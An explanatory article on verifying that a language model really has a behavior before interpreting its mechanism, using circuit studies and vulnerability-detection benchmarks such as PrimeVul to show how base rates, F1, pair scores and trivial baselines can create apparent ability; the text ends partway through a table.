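# Checking that a behavior is real before explaining its mechanism

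## What does an explanation of a mechanism assume about behavior?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by describing how its internal parts work. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the computation the network learns, so researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards. They usually study one behavior at a time, such as a language model picking the right name to finish a sentence. A behavior here is a regular relation between a model's inputs and outputs, stated in a way that researchers can measure.

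An explanation of how a network produces a behavior assumes that the network has that behavior. In the best-known studies, this was easy to confirm. It is much harder to confirm that a model can find security flaws in software, because a model can get a high test score even if it cannot tell flawed code from sound code. Researchers can check using the ordinary methods of experimental science: choosing a score that suits the data, comparing the model with simple predictors, testing it on examples they have not used before, and making sure the labels (the answers recorded in the dataset) are correct.

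### How a circuit study proceeds

Researchers can draw a neural network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry information between them. In a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at a single position. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers say produces a given behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a mechanism as the organization of a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), or of the transformations between them, that produces a particular behavior. Under this definition, researchers have to name a behavior before they can call anything a mechanism.

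*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that several earlier studies had followed. Researchers observe a behavior, build a dataset of prompts that elicit it, and choose a metric, a number computed from the output that measures how well the model performs the task. They decide how finely to divide the network, into layers, heads or single neurons. Then they run many interventions to try to remove every component and connection that the behavior does not need. The remaining components and connections form the circuit, and the researchers then test hypotheses about what each part of it does.

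The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes sentences about two people. In one sentence, Mary and John go to a store together, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Before looking for any components, the researchers measured the behavior using the difference between the two names' logits, which are the raw scores the model gives possible next words before converting them into probabilities. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name a mean probability of 49%.

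Researchers look for the components by ablating them, which means removing or averaging out a component's activity to see what changes in the output. The crudest way is to set the activity to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual level of activity. They therefore replaced a head's activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, where no name is the single right answer. This keeps the information that the head is outputting a name but erases which name it is.

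Activation patching replaces a model's activity on one input with its activity on another to test whether the output changes to match. The researchers run the model on a sentence with other names, store the activity of one head, and insert it while the model processes the original sentence. If the logit difference drops sharply, the head carried information that the task needs. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a refined version that traces the effect along chosen paths through the network. They found 26 heads that together carry out a simple procedure. Some heads detect that a name (John) has occurred twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

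They then tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's output. A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing irrelevant. The circuit did clearly better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests.

Conmy and colleagues later automated the search. Their algorithm visits each connection in turn, replaces the activity passing along it with activity from a contrasting prompt, and permanently deletes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. They tried it on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

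Some interpretability work uses probes instead of identifying circuits. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's grammatical category, from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a claim about what the model does with it needs separate evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against concluding that the model uses the information, since models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

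### Where the behavior enters

In this sequence, the claim about behavior comes first. Someone who assembles prompts to elicit a behavior is claiming that the model's outputs follow a pattern on those prompts. Conmy and colleagues state this as an assumption of their algorithm, in which the task consists of prompts "on which the model's predictions have a noticeable pattern". Someone who chooses a metric is claiming that it rises and falls with the behavior. Newer automated methods also start from a claim about behavior, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes them as searching for sparse subgraphs relevant to a target task. The ablations and patches that follow measure how the output changes, but they don't test whether the researchers named the pattern correctly.

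The contrasting input also matters. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that this input largely defines the task. If a patching experiment swaps a name in the sentence for a randomly chosen one, it measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether the model would produce the right name on its own.

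How strong a behavior looks depends on the prompts and the scoring. GPT-2 small reaches 99.3% on the name task when success means scoring "Mary" above "John". Mueller and colleagues had the model generate the answer on their own sentences and report 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. These studies differ in both prompts and scoring, so the gap between their figures does not isolate the effect of scoring. Still, comparing only two names counts a success even when the model would have generated a third word. All three figures are high enough to show that GPT-2 small has the behavior, so there is something for a circuit to explain.

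Mueller and colleagues write that for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful, the model should generally be able to perform the task well, including on the contrasting inputs. They therefore report each model's accuracy on each task before comparing any circuits. GPT-2 small scores 92% on names but 0% on addition and 9% on subtraction, so it has no addition behavior for a circuit to explain, at least with prompts of that kind.

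Researchers infer the role of a model's component by intervening on it and observing what the model then outputs, so every such inference depends on a measurement of behavior. Researchers often present mechanistic interpretability as the study of inner workings, in contrast to the study of behavior, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) calls this contrast misleading at best. There is still a good reason to look inside the model, because many different algorithms can produce the same answers and the answers alone do not reveal which one it uses.

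### Three questions about a claimed behavior

One check is whether the model beats the right baseline, which is the score reached without the ability under study. On questions with four options, random guessing gives 25%, so a score of 27% is very little evidence of the ability. Random guessing is often too weak a baseline. A stricter one is a trivial classifier, a simple predictor that cannot have the ability, such as one that uses only the input's length.

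An explanation of a mechanism assumes that the behavior is the one its name suggests. But a model can do well through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being what the label is about. The regularity is then real, and a real circuit may produce it, but the name is wrong. In *Position*, a paper on testing AI agents, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) give examples from robotics of how little a single score can reveal. In one experiment, a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off matched the scores of conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although driving motors this way can damage a physical machine. In another, a simple oscillator that took no sensor readings was competitive with trained walking policies. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the trained policies got much worse and the oscillator kept working.

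An explanation of a mechanism may assume that the behavior holds beyond the sample tested. Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates, so the figure of 99.3% describes only sentences of those 15 forms. Testing whether a result holds more widely requires held-out data, which are examples that researchers did not use to train the model or find the circuit. Mueller and colleagues built a private test set for the name task, with names and objects that do not occur in the public data, to detect circuits tuned to particular words.

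### What philosophers of science add

Philosophers have studied how mechanisms depend on behavior mostly in biology and neuroscience, and they call whatever is being explained the "phenomenon". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely accepted minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts that are responsible for it because of how their activities and interactions are organized. Every mechanism is therefore a mechanism of something, a point known as Glennan's Law after the philosopher Stuart Glennan. Which parts belong to the mechanism depends on their relevance to the phenomenon, so an error about the phenomenon carries over to the list of parts. Scientists may choose which phenomenon to study, but the entry adds that "the phenomenon has to exist (unlike the id or witches)".

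Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe in *Explanation* that in biology, identifying phenomena "precedes and invites explaining them". Craver goes further in *When mechanistic models explain*, arguing that a mechanistic explanation must begin with an accurate and complete characterization of the phenomenon. His example is the action potential, the electrical pulse by which a nerve cell sends a signal. Characterizing it requires knowing what triggers the pulse, what shape it has, what prevents it, what alters it (such as the diameter of the cell), how it behaves under artificial laboratory conditions, and which side effects accompany it. The poison tetrodotoxin, for instance, prevents the pulse by blocking the channels through which sodium flows. These details are needed because two proposed mechanisms can account equally well for the normal pulse and differ only in what should happen when something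 blocks or disturbs it. Craver concludes that an explanation can therefore fail because someone mischaracterized the phenomenon or characterized only part of it.

By this standard, an average score on one dataset is a thin description, like knowing only that the pulse occurs under ordinary conditions. Williams and colleagues draw on work by Craver and the philosopher Lindley Darden to make this point about neural networks. They argue that behavioral studies supply the targets for explanation and narrow down the mechanisms that could produce them. They consider benchmark scores too narrow for this purpose and ask for experiments that map unexpected behavior in edge cases and patterns of breakdown.

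Checking a behavior and explaining its mechanism can overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel and his co-author Richardson describe a search that starts with a provisional characterization of the phenomenon, which they expect scientists to revise as they learn about the parts. They call this "reconstituting the phenomenon". For example, if researchers look for the circuit behind flaw detection and find components that track the length of the code, they have learned that the behavior was not flaw detection and should rename it.

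Researchers still need to check the behavior beforehand, even though the search for its mechanism can correct a wrong name. That correction happens only if they run experiments that could expose the error, and even a renamed behavior has to be a regularity that someone has measured. Craver's demand for completeness seems better suited to a finished explanation than to a first attempt. To begin work, researchers need only a measured regularity and a name for it that they are prepared to give up. Hu and colleagues also ask researchers to specify the target precisely enough to determine what kind of organization an explanation has to capture.

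### Finding security flaws in C and C++ code

All three questions are hard to answer for vulnerability detection, a task in which a model receives the source code of a single function and outputs whether it has a security flaw. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) surveys five years of research on machine learning for vulnerability detection and finds that nine in ten papers define the problem this way. In interpretability research, *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) describes a sparse circuit for the task, with attention heads that supposedly recognize signs of safe code.

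Labeling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would be very expensive, so researchers take the labels from the history of software projects. Programmers record each change to a program as a commit. When a commit repairs a security flaw, researchers label the version of the function before the commit as vulnerable and the repaired version as benign. But a commit may change several functions when only some of them had anything to do with the flaw.

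*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions with stricter labeling rules. One rule labels a function vulnerable only if it is the sole function that a security commit changed. Another uses human experts' descriptions of publicly known flaws in the National Vulnerability Database to identify the function at fault. Repaired functions and functions that the same commits left unchanged count as benign. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects. The base rate, the share of examples in the class of interest, is therefore about 3%. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) notes that the data is split chronologically into training, validation and test sets.

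PrimeVul also contains pairs, each consisting of a vulnerable function and the same function after the commit that fixed it. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* counts 5,480 pairs, covering 88 types of weakness. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines a sample of 187 pairs, in which the most common type is the out-of-bounds write, where a program writes data outside the memory reserved for it. The fix can be as small as one added line that checks the length of the data first. According to *Learning to Focus* (2025), the two versions in a pair share at least 80% of their code.

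Pairs are useful because the two versions have much the same length, vocabulary and style, so a model can get little help from any of these. According to *Trusting the Tool*, a model that reasons about the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. A model's pair-correct score is the share of pairs on which it does both. Several other benchmarks have since adopted pairs, including PairVul and JitVul, which *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) lists.

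### Counting right and wrong verdicts

For single functions, the usual scores all derive from four counts. Suppose that a model examines 1,000 functions, of which 30 are vulnerable, about the proportion in PrimeVul, and that it flags 60 of the 1,000. These invented counts show one way the verdicts could fall:

| | Function is vulnerable | Function is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 18 true positives | 42 false positives |
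| Model clears it | 12 false negatives | 928 true negatives |

A true positive is a vulnerable function that the model flags, and a false positive is a benign function that it flags. A false negative is a vulnerable function that the model doesn't flag, and a true negative is a benign function that it doesn't flag.

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (18 + 928) / 1,000, or 94.6%.
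- Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable: 18 / 60, or 30%.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags: 18 / 30, or 60%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 40%.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything when flaws are rare. The flag rate, the share of all functions that the model calls vulnerable, rightly or wrongly, is 6% here, twice the base rate. The same verdicts score between 30% and 94.6%, depending on the measure, so a reader who sees only one score can easily be misled. The 928 true negatives account for nearly all of the accuracy and are not used in precision, recall or F1.

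## How can class balance and the choice of score create an apparent ability?

A program that answers "safe" for every function cannot find flaws, but it would get 95.5% accuracy on BigVul, a widely used dataset of C and C++ functions, because only 4.5% of them are vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme give this example in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. On a dataset that is half vulnerable and half benign, a program that always answers "vulnerable" gets an F1 of 0.67. Some published detectors score little better than these programs. A detector's baseline should therefore be at least the best score a constant answer can get on the same data and measure.

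### Accuracy when flaws are rare

PrimeVul's test split holds 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, a base rate of 2.7%, so always answering "safe" gets 97.3% accuracy. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding and colleagues trained five code models on BigVul and, separately, on PrimeVul, then tested all ten versions on PrimeVul. Accuracy ran from 96.65% to 97.27%, so no version beat the constant answer. The most accurate, a version of UniXcoder, came close because it nearly always answered "safe" too. When tested on pairs of one vulnerable and one benign function, it labeled both safe in 98.76% of them.

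Low accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability either. On PrimeVul, which has 36 benign functions for each vulnerable one, a detector that finds real flaws but raises some false alarms can easily score below a program that never flags anything. Other datasets are even more lopsided. *An investigation of Quality Issues in Vulnerability Detection Datasets* (Guo and Bettaieb, 2023) compared the class sizes of 27 datasets and found more secure than vulnerable functions in all but one. The most extreme, with code from the telephone software Asterisk, had 325 secure functions for each vulnerable one, so a program that always answered "safe" would be 99.7% accurate.

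### What F1 a guessing model gets

A program that always answers "safe" gets an F1 of zero. But a model can raise its F1 simply by flagging more functions. Suppose a model flags each function with probability p, whatever the code says, and that a share b of the functions is vulnerable. On average the model flags a share p of the vulnerable functions, so its recall is p. The functions it flags are a random sample of the whole dataset, so its precision is b. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

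F1 = 2bp / (b + p)

On a balanced set b is 1/2, and the formula becomes

F1 = 2p / (1 + 2p)

On a balanced set, a model that flags a quarter of the functions at random gets an F1 of 0.33, one that flags half gets 0.50, and one that flags all of them gets 0.67. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier that gives every example the same score gets its highest expected F1 by calling every example positive. The F1 from flagging everything depends on the base rate, and at PrimeVul's 2.7% it is only 0.05.

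Devign, another popular dataset, is close to balanced, with 47.9% of its functions vulnerable, so calling every function vulnerable gives an F1 of about 0.65. The best published F1 that Risse and colleagues found was 0.68. The gap is wider on accuracy, where the best published result was 67.6% and always answering "safe" gets 52.1%. The accuracy gap is evidence that models pick up something in Devign that separates the two classes, but the F1 scores alone barely show it.

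### What balancing a test set changes

If researchers test on equal numbers of vulnerable and benign functions, a constant answer gets only 50% accuracy, and random flagging averages 50% whatever fraction of functions it flags. But balancing also raises precision, because the test set then has far fewer benign functions to flag by mistake.

A hypothetical detector flags 80% of vulnerable functions and 10% of benign ones. The table applies these rates to a balanced set of 1,000 functions and to 10,000 functions at PrimeVul's base rate.

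| | Balanced set | PrimeVul's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions, and how many the detector flags | 500, flags 400 | 270, flags 216 |
| Benign functions, and how many the detector flags | 500, flags 50 | 9,730, flags 973 |
| Precision | 89% | 18% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |

The detector flags the same share of vulnerable functions and the same share of benign functions in both columns. About one flag in nine is a false alarm on the balanced set, compared with more than four in five at PrimeVul's base rate. To keep its precision of 89% at that base rate, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of benign functions to about 0.3%. Its accuracy there is 90%, lower than the 97.3% that a program would get by never flagging anything, although the detector clearly can tell the two classes apart.

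A balanced test can show whether a model separates the classes, but its precision and F1 do not apply to ordinary code, which has a different mix of vulnerable and benign functions. Ding and colleagues proposed a score that depends less on this mix. They set the detector's threshold so that it flags at most 0.5% of benign functions, then report the share of vulnerable functions it misses. CodeBERT, an older code model, had 95.57% accuracy and an F1 of 0.63 when they trained and tested it on BigVul, but it missed 82% of the vulnerable functions under the 0.5% limit.

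### A null model for pairs

A set of pairs is balanced because each pair has one function that should be flagged and one that should not. If researchers score the functions one by one, a model that flags every function still gets an F1 of 0.67. If they count a pair as correct only when the model classifies both functions correctly, the same model scores zero.

Each pair has four possible outcomes. To interpret how often each occurs, researchers need a null model, which describes what they would observe if the ability were absent. The simplest one flags each function independently with probability p, whether it is the vulnerable version or the patched one.

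| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Share under the null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | cleared | p(1 − p) |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | p² |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | (1 − p)² |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | p(1 − p) |

When p is 0.5, each outcome occurs in 25% of pairs. When p is 0.9, the null model flags both versions in 81% of pairs and gets 9% right. The pair-correct score therefore still depends on the flag rate, and a model with no ability maximizes it by flagging half of all functions. The net score, which subtracts the reversed pairs from the correct ones, is zero for the null model at every value of p.

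The subtraction works even when a model's two verdicts on a pair are not independent. The correct pairs and the both-flagged pairs together are all the pairs in which the model flagged the vulnerable version. The reversed pairs and the both-flagged pairs together are all those in which it flagged the patched version. The both-flagged pairs cancel, which leaves

net score = share of vulnerable versions flagged − share of patched versions flagged

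A model gets a positive net score only if it flags vulnerable versions more often than patched ones, but a very high or very low flag rate limits the score. A model that flags 90% of all functions can score at most 20 points, even if it never reverses a pair.

Counting reversed pairs changes the interpretation of an early GPT-4 result. Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about PrimeVul's pairs. It got 12.9% of them right, while random guessing got 22.7%, and they concluded that GPT-4 did no better than guessing. But random guessing also reversed 24.7% of the pairs, while GPT-4 reversed only 8.3%. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives a net score of 4.6 points for GPT-4 and about −2 for guessing. This is weak evidence of ability, but it doesn't put GPT-4 below chance.

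Pair-correct alone can also make a model look better than it is. In *MiST* (2026), models with 8 and 32 billion parameters got 19% and 21% of PrimeVul's pairs right after training on cybersecurity material and on PrimeVul itself. A model that flagged 72% of functions at random would get 20%. A reader also needs the share of reversed pairs before counting such a result as detection.

### Sixty-eight models under one protocol

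In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (September 2026), Maciej Cichoń and Bartłomiej Dmitruk measured how much published scores depend on how researchers compute them. They tested seven models through their providers' interfaces: OpenAI's gpt-5.2, Anthropic's opus-4.8, xAI's grok-4.3, two DeepSeek models (r1 and v3.2) and two from the Qwen3 family (qwen3-8b and qwen3-coder). They also tested 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, that they hosted themselves.

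The researchers gave each model one function at a time and told it to begin its answer with the line "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". They sampled three answers per function and took the majority verdict. Most models could write up to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. The researchers tested the seven provider-hosted models on six sets of pairs: PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul, JitVul, SecLLMHolmes and a new set of 5,705 pairs pooled from several sources. They tested the open models on 1,000 pairs from the pooled set.

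Across all 42 combinations of the seven models and six sets, pair-correct was between 6% and 25%, while F1 on the same answers was between 0.36 and 0.68. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared the measures using Spearman's correlation, which is +1 when two measures rank the results in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. F1 correlated at +0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions, but at only +0.16 with pair-correct. The 95% interval for the second correlation ran from −0.16 to +0.46, so F1 and pair-correct may be unrelated. The model with the highest F1 did not have the highest pair-correct on any of the six sets.

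The same pattern appears in other researchers' tables. In one comparison on PairVul, always guessing "vulnerable" gave the best F1 of any method, 0.67, but got no pairs right. On JitVul, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66 but got 1% of the pairs right.

They then compared all 68 models with the null model. For 37 of them, all open models, the 95% interval of the net score included zero. Flag rates among these 37 ran from 3% to 100%. Thirty models had a net score reliably above zero, between 3 and 22 points, and one was below zero. Seven open models that developers had tuned for security work scored only between −3 and +4 points. A model whose interval includes zero may still have a very slight ability, which the test could miss because the intervals extend a few points in each direction with 1,000 pairs.

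The null model did not fit in one respect, its assumption that the two verdicts on a pair are independent. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than that assumption predicts. Opus-4.8, for example, flagged 63% of functions, so it would flag both versions in 40% of pairs if its verdicts were independent, but it did so in 53%. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend mostly on the text that the two versions share. If so, a researcher who looked for the mechanism behind these verdicts would mostly be explaining how a model reacts to a general kind of code, not how it recognizes the flaw.

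### Comparing gpt-5.2 with opus-4.8

The following table gives their results for two of the models on the 1,000 pooled pairs, next to a program that flags everything.

| | gpt-5.2 | opus-4.8 | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 11.1% | 17.7% | 0% |
| Both flagged | 81.9% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Both cleared | 5.1% | 27.1% | 0% |
| Reversed pairs | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Net score (points) | 9.2 | 15.8 | 0 |
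| F1 | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.667 |

Gpt-5.2 has a higher F1 than opus-4.8, whose F1 is lower than that of a program that flags everything. But opus-4.8 has a much higher net score than either. Gpt-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable versions and 84% of the patched ones, while opus-4.8 flagged 71% and 55%. Gpt-5.2 separated the two versions less well, but its extra flags gave it higher recall, which was enough to raise its F1 on a balanced set.

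The much smaller qwen3-8b shows why the reversed pairs matter. It got 20.7% of the pairs right, more than opus-4.8, but reversed 11.2%, so its net score was 9.5 points, close to that of gpt-5.2.

### Other choices in the protocol

Cichoń and Dmitruk also varied how much the models could write and how their verdicts were read. They had three language models read each full analysis and judge what it concluded, then compared these judgments with the verdict lines. Scoring by the judgments instead of the verdict lines changed pair-correct by a median of 0.1 points. The change was much larger for a few models, because their analyses contradicted their verdict lines. One gpt-oss-20b variant, modified to stop it refusing requests, wrote "vulnerable" for both versions in 99% of pairs. It got 0.6% of pairs right when scored by its verdict lines and 16% to 18% when scored by the judges' readings.

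With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, as in PrimeVul's released configuration, gpt-5.2 failed to reach a verdict in 19% of them. Raising the limit to 32,768 tokens removed these failures, but pair-correct rose by only 2.2 points on the 90 pairs the researchers compared, and the interval for that increase included zero.

Scores were 29 to 59 points higher with F1 than with pair-correct. This gap somewhat overstates the disagreement between the two measures, because they have different scales and would give different scores even if they ranked the models identically. The correlations are better evidence of disagreement because they show that F1 ranks the models differently from pair-correct.

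The study was also limited to a single prompt, and the researchers did not measure how much its wording mattered. On the sets of 200 sampled pairs, differences of 3 points between models are within the noise. The models also saw each function without the rest of the program. A probe on the models' activations ranked the two versions far better than their verdicts did, so the low scores do not mean that the code lacks usable signal.

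### Results for newer models

Researchers have since tested Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, on PrimeVul's pairs. In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent repeatedly rewrite a harness, the instructions and code around a model, using feedback from other datasets. They then tested the resulting harnesses on 430 PrimeVul pairs, again one function at a time. A harness they developed with Opus 4.6 raised pair-correct on Opus 5 by 14.7 points, to about 1.7 times the starting figure. A test with one fixed prompt can therefore underestimate a model considerably.

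Ceka and colleagues also compared several published methods that all use GPT-4o, on 435 pairs. ConfColl had the highest F1, 0.63, but got the fewest pairs right, 22. It flagged 83% of vulnerable versions and 80% of patched ones, which gives a net score of 2.5 points. Their own best harness got 103 pairs right, with an F1 of 0.49 and a net score of 9.7 points. The original harness had a net score of 4.1 points, so the improvement did not come only from a change in the flag rate.

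The highest result comes from *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026), which gave models search tools and access to the surrounding repository. One agent proposed dangerous statements and a second agent checked them. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, Opus 5.5 got 84 right, flagged both versions in 103, cleared both in 8 and reversed 5. Its net score is 39.5 points, far above what the null model can explain. The model, the procedure and the available code all differ from the September study, so one cannot tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

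F1 still follows the flag rate in these newer results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 had similar net scores in the same test, 23 and 18.5 points, but their F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.51 suggest a large difference in ability. DeepSeek flagged both versions in 108 pairs, while Qwen cleared both in 107.

A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong explanation. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this in 30.3% of correct verdicts from ten older models. Opus 5.5 did better. For 73 of its 84 correct pairs, it also identified a statement that makes the code exploitable and explained why.

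Even so, the base rate limits how useful this ability is in practice. Opus 5.5 flagged 94% of the vulnerable versions and 54% of the patched ones, so its precision on the balanced pairs was 63%. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if only 3% of functions were vulnerable, precision would fall to about 5%, and a developer would have to inspect about 20 flagged functions to find one vulnerable one. The actual precision could be higher, because their calculation assumes the model flags ordinary benign functions as often as it flags freshly patched ones, which closely resemble vulnerable code.

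## What would a trivial classifier score on the same data?

Constant answers and random flagging ignore the code, so a model can beat both by using any feature that correlates with the labels, such as the length of a function. A trivial classifier shows how high a score such features can produce. Researchers remove the information that the ability under study requires from each example, train a predictor on what remains, and test it on the same test set as the model. If the predictor matches the model, the model's score is not evidence of the ability, because the predictor got the same score without it.

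Word counts, for example, contain too little information to find flaws. Suppose a function checks the length of some data and then writes the data to memory. Moving the check after the write creates a flaw but leaves the word counts unchanged, so even a powerful predictor that uses only word counts must give both versions the same verdict. It can still score well if vulnerable functions in the dataset tend to contain different words from benign ones.

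### Answering from half of the question

In 2018 two groups tried this on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. For SNLI, a large dataset of such examples, crowd workers saw a photo's caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test examples right, while always choosing the most common answer got 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts, the classifier got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for the most common answer.

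The workers' writing habits revealed the answers. Words like "nobody" and "never" suggested that a hypothesis was false. To write a true one, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal" and "outdoors" suggested that a hypothesis was true, and the example in their instructions had used both words. Hypotheses that the premise neither proved nor ruled out tended to be longer.

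Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common answer on six datasets and equally well on the other four. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that read both sentences. They recommended that researchers report this baseline alongside their own models' results.

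Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, went further and removed the cues. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, on a task where it had to pick which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do. BERT's best run got 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. But when Niven and Kao trained BERT on the two statements without the claim or the reason, its best run still got 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in exactly one of the two statements in 64% of examples. In those examples, the statement with "not" was the right one 61% of the time.

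They then added a copy of each example with the claim negated, which made the other statement the right one, so every word now occurred equally often in right and wrong statements. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its mean and median were 50%, the score for guessing. The fall to chance shows that BERT had depended on cues in the statements, whereas the 71% score from the statements alone showed only that a model could succeed using them.

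### Code metrics against language models

Software engineers have long used code metrics, simple counts that describe a piece of code. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) used 23 of them as a baseline for vulnerability detection, all computed from a function's syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. Twelve measure complexity, for example by counting loops, return statements or local variables. Five count patterns that may point to poor design, such as "goto" statements, and three count memory operations. The last three describe the tree itself, for example by its number of nodes. None of the metrics measures whether a length check comes before the write it should protect.

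An automated tool that selects and combines standard learning methods built a classifier from the 23 numbers in ten minutes. The researchers also trained five code language models on PrimeVul and repeated every experiment ten times. They prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step about a sample of 2,000 test functions, without training it on the dataset. The scores below are percentages, so an F1 of 20 here equals 0.20 in the earlier sections.

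| Predictor | Parameters | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.32 | 13.80 | 62.22 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.69 | 13.32 | 67.23 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.50 | 13.38 | 69.19 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 18.57 | 13.22 | 63.23 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.48 | 11.68 | 68.36 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 17.09 | 12.46 | 72.25 |
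| GPT-4o | not published | 5.31 | 2.50 | 54.17 |
| Random guessing | none | 4.42 | 2.33 | 50.15 |

UniXcoder's lead of 0.37 F1 points is well within its 90% interval of ±1.43 points. The other four code models scored below the metrics. A classifier given only the number of local variables reached over 90% of the F1 of all 23 metrics combined, enough to beat StarCoder 2. Seven other metrics each reached more than 75% of the combined F1 on their own. Leaving out any single metric made little difference, so the result does not depend on any one of them. Two neural networks that work on graphs of the code reached an F1 of at most 17.8, and conventional scanning tools reached at most 14.2.

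The tie between the metrics classifier and the language models depends partly on the score. Balanced accuracy averages the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags and the share of benign functions that it clears. All five code models beat the metrics classifier on this score, StarCoder 2 by ten points. Because so few functions in PrimeVul are vulnerable, one missed flaw lowers balanced accuracy as much as about 40 false alarms, so the score favors models that flag more. The average scores imply that StarCoder 2 flagged roughly 57% of vulnerable functions and 12% of benign ones, while the metrics classifier flagged roughly 28% and 3.5%. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this problem because it summarizes precision and recall at every threshold, and by that measure the metrics classifier does as well as any of the language models. The tie therefore seems real for ranking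 functions by risk.

Every predictor in the table except GPT-4o scores far above random guessing, so PrimeVul's labels do correlate with the size and complexity of functions, as expected, since a long function has more places for a flaw. But UniXcoder's F1 is not evidence that it does anything beyond estimating size and complexity, so it doesn't justify studying the model's verdicts as an example of flaw detection. The language models in the study are old and small by current standards. Opus 5.5's net score of 39.5 points on PrimeVul's pairs needs a separate comparison with a trivial classifier that sees the same pairs.

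### Word counts on three datasets

Risse, Liu and Böhme found much the same on older datasets. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, they trained a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, only on how many times each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column below gives the score of the best constant answer, calculated from each dataset's base rate.

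| Dataset and score | Best published result | Word counts | Best constant answer |
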